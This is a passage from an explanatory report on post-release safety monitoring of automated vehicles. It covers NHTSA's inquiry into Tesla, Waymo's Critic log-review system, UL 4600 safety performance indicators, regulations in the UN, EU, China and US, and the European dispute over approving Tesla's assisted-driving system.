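- the time from when an obstruction comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to the driver alert
- pictures of the car's planned path before each crash, including the relevant road users
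- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

The agency also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes had caused the system to miss more real hazards. It asked about public statements too, including a post by chief executive Elon Musk that the software "can operate in all conditions".

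These questions show how an architecture can help an investigator even when one network does the driving. The monitor has its own training data and threshold, so NHTSA can assess its errors without interpreting the driving network's weights. The planned path and the detected road users may help explain the crashes, but as with Tesla's other prompted outputs, someone would have to show that the path depended on the detected road users.

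As of early December 2026, three years after the fatal crash, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to its investigation. The public can follow only part of the investigation. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in federal filings but report that redactions limit what outsiders can learn from those filings.

### Waymo's Critic

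Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first school-bus case three days before the first citation. The company's public account of how it searches its driving records centres on the Critic, the separate AI system mentioned earlier. Waymo uses it to review the millions of miles its cars drive each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic looks for breaches of traffic law and unsafe behaviour, and also for lesser faults such as an unsteady turn. Its findings start a cycle:

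1. The Critic, or feedback from riders and local communities, points to a problem.
2. Software extracts the relevant recordings and labels them automatically.
3. Engineers retrain the models on these examples.
4. They test the new version in simulation.
5. The version goes through Waymo's safety review before release.

If a car drives past a stopped bus, its log may contain no error message, because the driving software treated the decision as acceptable. A separate reviewer that checks the recording against the traffic rule can still flag the event. The reviewer can also use data from after the event, which was not available when the software made the decision.

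The Critic's independence depends on its inputs. It would miss a violation if it relied on the car's wrong reading of a bus's signals, but it might find one by interpreting the camera images itself. A remote agent's mistake could also hide a violation. In the January case, the car's next move would look correct if the log stored the agent's "No" as a fact. Waymo has not published how many violations the Critic misses or whether it found the school-bus cases, and the recall report refers only to "field monitoring".

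### Safety performance indicators

Engineers who review logs end up with a long list of events and have to decide which ones cast doubt on the vehicle's safety. They can do this with safety performance indicators. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes these indicators part of the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Each indicator pairs one claim in that argument with a measurement and a limit. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the claim is false and the argument that rests on it no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

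Suppose a safety case claims that a robotaxi drives off too early at no more than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. The fleet meets 1,500 such buses each school day, so at the claimed rate it should drive off too early about once every seven school days. Three cases in one day would be very unlikely, because at an expected 0.15 cases a day the chance is

1 − e^(−0.15) × (1 + 0.15 + 0.15²/2) ≈ 0.0005

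or about one school day in 2,000. Engineers would have good reason to reject the claim that evening, whereas a crash rate might not change for years.

An ordinary performance measure, such as average comfort or distance between interventions, can get worse without contradicting anything in the safety case. An indicator can also test an assumption about people or surroundings. The claims below are illustrations, not taken from the companies' own safety cases.

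| Case | Claim | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Test drivers watch the road | Share of driving time spent looking elsewhere |
| Uber | Object labels are stable enough to predict paths | Label changes per tracked object |
| Waymo | Cars wait until a bus's signals stop | Early departures per 10,000 buses |
| Waymo | Remote agents identify active signals correctly | Wrong answers in a sample that others review |
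| Tesla | Drivers get a warning in time to react | Share of low-visibility events with a late warning or none |

The first indicator needs only the video recordings Uber already had. The second needs readable intermediate results. The last needs an independent way to find low-visibility events, because a count based on the monitor's own alerts would leave out every case the monitor missed.

Indicators cover only the claims that engineers thought to write down. If no claim in a safety case concerns people crossing away from a crosswalk, no indicator will measure how the software responds to them. A company therefore also needs to run open-ended searches, review complaints and investigate crashes, and should add a claim to its safety case when one of these reveals something new. Limits for rare events have the same statistical problems as the fleet counts in the previous section.

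### What the rules require

Regulators have started to make monitoring after release a legal duty. Their rules differ in how much they require, and whether they apply to a system depends on its level of automation. A person supervises a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's, all the time. A Level 4 system never needs a person to take over within its operational design domain, unlike the Level 3 systems described earlier.

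In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving systems. A manufacturer must have a safety management system (organised procedures for finding and controlling risks) and present a safety case for the vehicle. Authorities audit both and test the vehicle. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and each vehicle must store data about automated driving. The rules do not prescribe modules, a checker or any other architecture, but the manufacturer must show that its design is safe.

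European Union Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to report serious occurrences promptly and to submit regular evidence on whether performance in the field matches what the authority assessed before approval. The vehicle must record events such as the system switching on or off, emergency manoeuvres and failures. Manufacturers can choose how to design the system, but must describe its main functions and how they connect, along with the rest of how it is built.

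**China.** In August 2026 China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks, effective 1 July 2027. Manufacturers must maintain safety assurance throughout a product's life and test their systems in simulation, on test sites and on roads, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Level 3 vehicles must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The responsible ministry mentions no required architecture in its summary. A separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recording for automated driving.

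In the United States, NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. A 2021 standing order, since amended, requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system or Level 2 assistance was in use shortly beforehand, with a five-day deadline for the most serious. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. Because the order covers crashes, it would not have required Waymo to report cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone. NHTSA also has a performance rule for automated driving on its agenda (RIN 2127-AM99), but it does not yet bind manufacturers.

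| Rules | After release | Data recording | Required architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of June 2026 | Monitoring and reports to authorities | Required on board | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Reports of serious events and regular reviews | Required on board | None, but the maker must describe its design |
| China's standard of August 2026 | Safety assurance throughout the product's life | Covered by a separate standard | None mentioned by the ministry |
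| US standing order | Reports of certain crashes | Not required by the order | None |

Leaving the architecture open lets manufacturers improve their designs without waiting for new legislation, but it also lets them satisfy a recording rule without storing the data engineers need to explain a failure. A record that automated driving was on and that the car braked 0.2 seconds before impact would be enough to establish who was driving. In the Tempe crash, such a record alone would not have shown that the software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds earlier.

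### Approval by behaviour

*A Laboratory on the Road*, by Magnus Eriksson (2026) of Lund University, examines what the European approach means for the public. Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque: companies keep it secret, most people lack the skills to read it, and machine learning does not work in ways that match human reasoning. He adds a fourth, which is that when a system interacts with an open physical environment, even someone who fully understood the software could not list everything it would do in traffic.

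Eriksson finds that Regulation 2022/1426 deals with uncertainty in three ways. Operational design domains limit where the vehicle may drive by itself. Scenario-based tests assess how the whole system behaves rather than how individual components work. Road tests and surveillance after release continue the assessment, so testing and use are no longer separate stages. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty. Manufacturers and regulators keep adjusting the technology and the rules once vehicles are on the market, in what he calls a real-world experiment with the public as its subjects.

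No approval test can cover the distance needed to measure the rate of fatal accidents, which supports his description. The school-bus failures also support it, because they came from an update to cars already in service and depended on how the software interpreted other road users' intentions.

Whether this arrangement is acceptable depends largely on how well surveillance works. A regulator could reply to Eriksson that every new vehicle technology has some risks that appear only in use, and that a staged release with mandatory reports is better than one without them. That reply is more convincing when a company corrects a fault within weeks than when an investigation remains open after two years. It also assumes that the authority receives enough information to recognise a problem. If the authority assesses only whole-system behaviour, it may learn that cars pass school buses but not that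 they do so for two different reasons, and it could then mistake a fix for the first for a fix for both.

### The dispute over Tesla in Europe

European regulators are now deciding how much evidence to demand before release, and how much to collect afterwards, for Tesla's supervised system. The company now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly Full Self-Driving. Regulation 2022/1426 does not apply because a person remains responsible for the driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, instead used Article 39 of the EU's general approval law, an exemption for new technology that does not fit existing requirements. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those requirements would ensure.

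RDW granted Tesla's FSD Supervised an approval that was at first valid only in the Netherlands. According to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, Ford had already used the same route for hands-off driving on motorways. RDW denies that it merely accepted Tesla's figures. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it conducted its own tests, checked how Tesla had collected its data and concluded that the system meets the requirements. RDW also stresses that the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver must be ready to take over immediately, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026).

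Tesla argues that the existing rules are an obstacle to safety. In November 2025 it called many of them "outdated" and said that changing its software to satisfy every one would make the system "unsafe and unusable". It cited internal tests over more than a million kilometres in 17 European countries but, as ArenaEV noted, did not publish how often drivers had to take over. Without that number, readers cannot judge from the distance how well the software drove.

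The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, has campaigned against rapid approval. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that the system appears to go beyond even the forthcoming UN rules for driver assistance. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* urges governments to wait for evidence from Dutch roads and for public answers from someone other than the manufacturer. RDW had stated that correct use of the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety", but ETSC replies that no public evidence shows either that the system improves safety or that it creates no new risks.

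RDW may have good evidence that it has not published, so the council's objection does not show that the system is unsafe. But other governments and independent researchers have not seen the data, so they cannot check RDW's conclusion. RDW's claim also depends on drivers using the system correctly. An approval test can hardly measure whether they do so over months of ordinary driving, after they have come to trust it.

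ETSC points out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes. In June it called for independent investigations with public findings. It also cited a Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, and Swedish doubts about how the system handles speed limits. Independent investigations would be useful whether or not the approval was justified, because a manufacturer can find a fault through its own monitoring without other companies or the public ever learning of it.

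According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), pressure from France, Germany and other countries led Tesla to tighten its driver monitoring and to reduce how far drivers can let the car exceed the posted limit, from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which shortens the braking distance from 43 to 23 metres at a deceleration of 5 m/s². An official can observe both changes from inside the car, and neither depends on how the driving network works internally. This fits Eriksson's description of regulators who judge the whole system.

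EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's assisted-driving system across the EU. Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission confirmed in December that Tesla has to make further safety-related changes before EU-wide approval. France had been one of the most vocal critics, but announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Its transport ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and prompt responses to French drivers' feedback.
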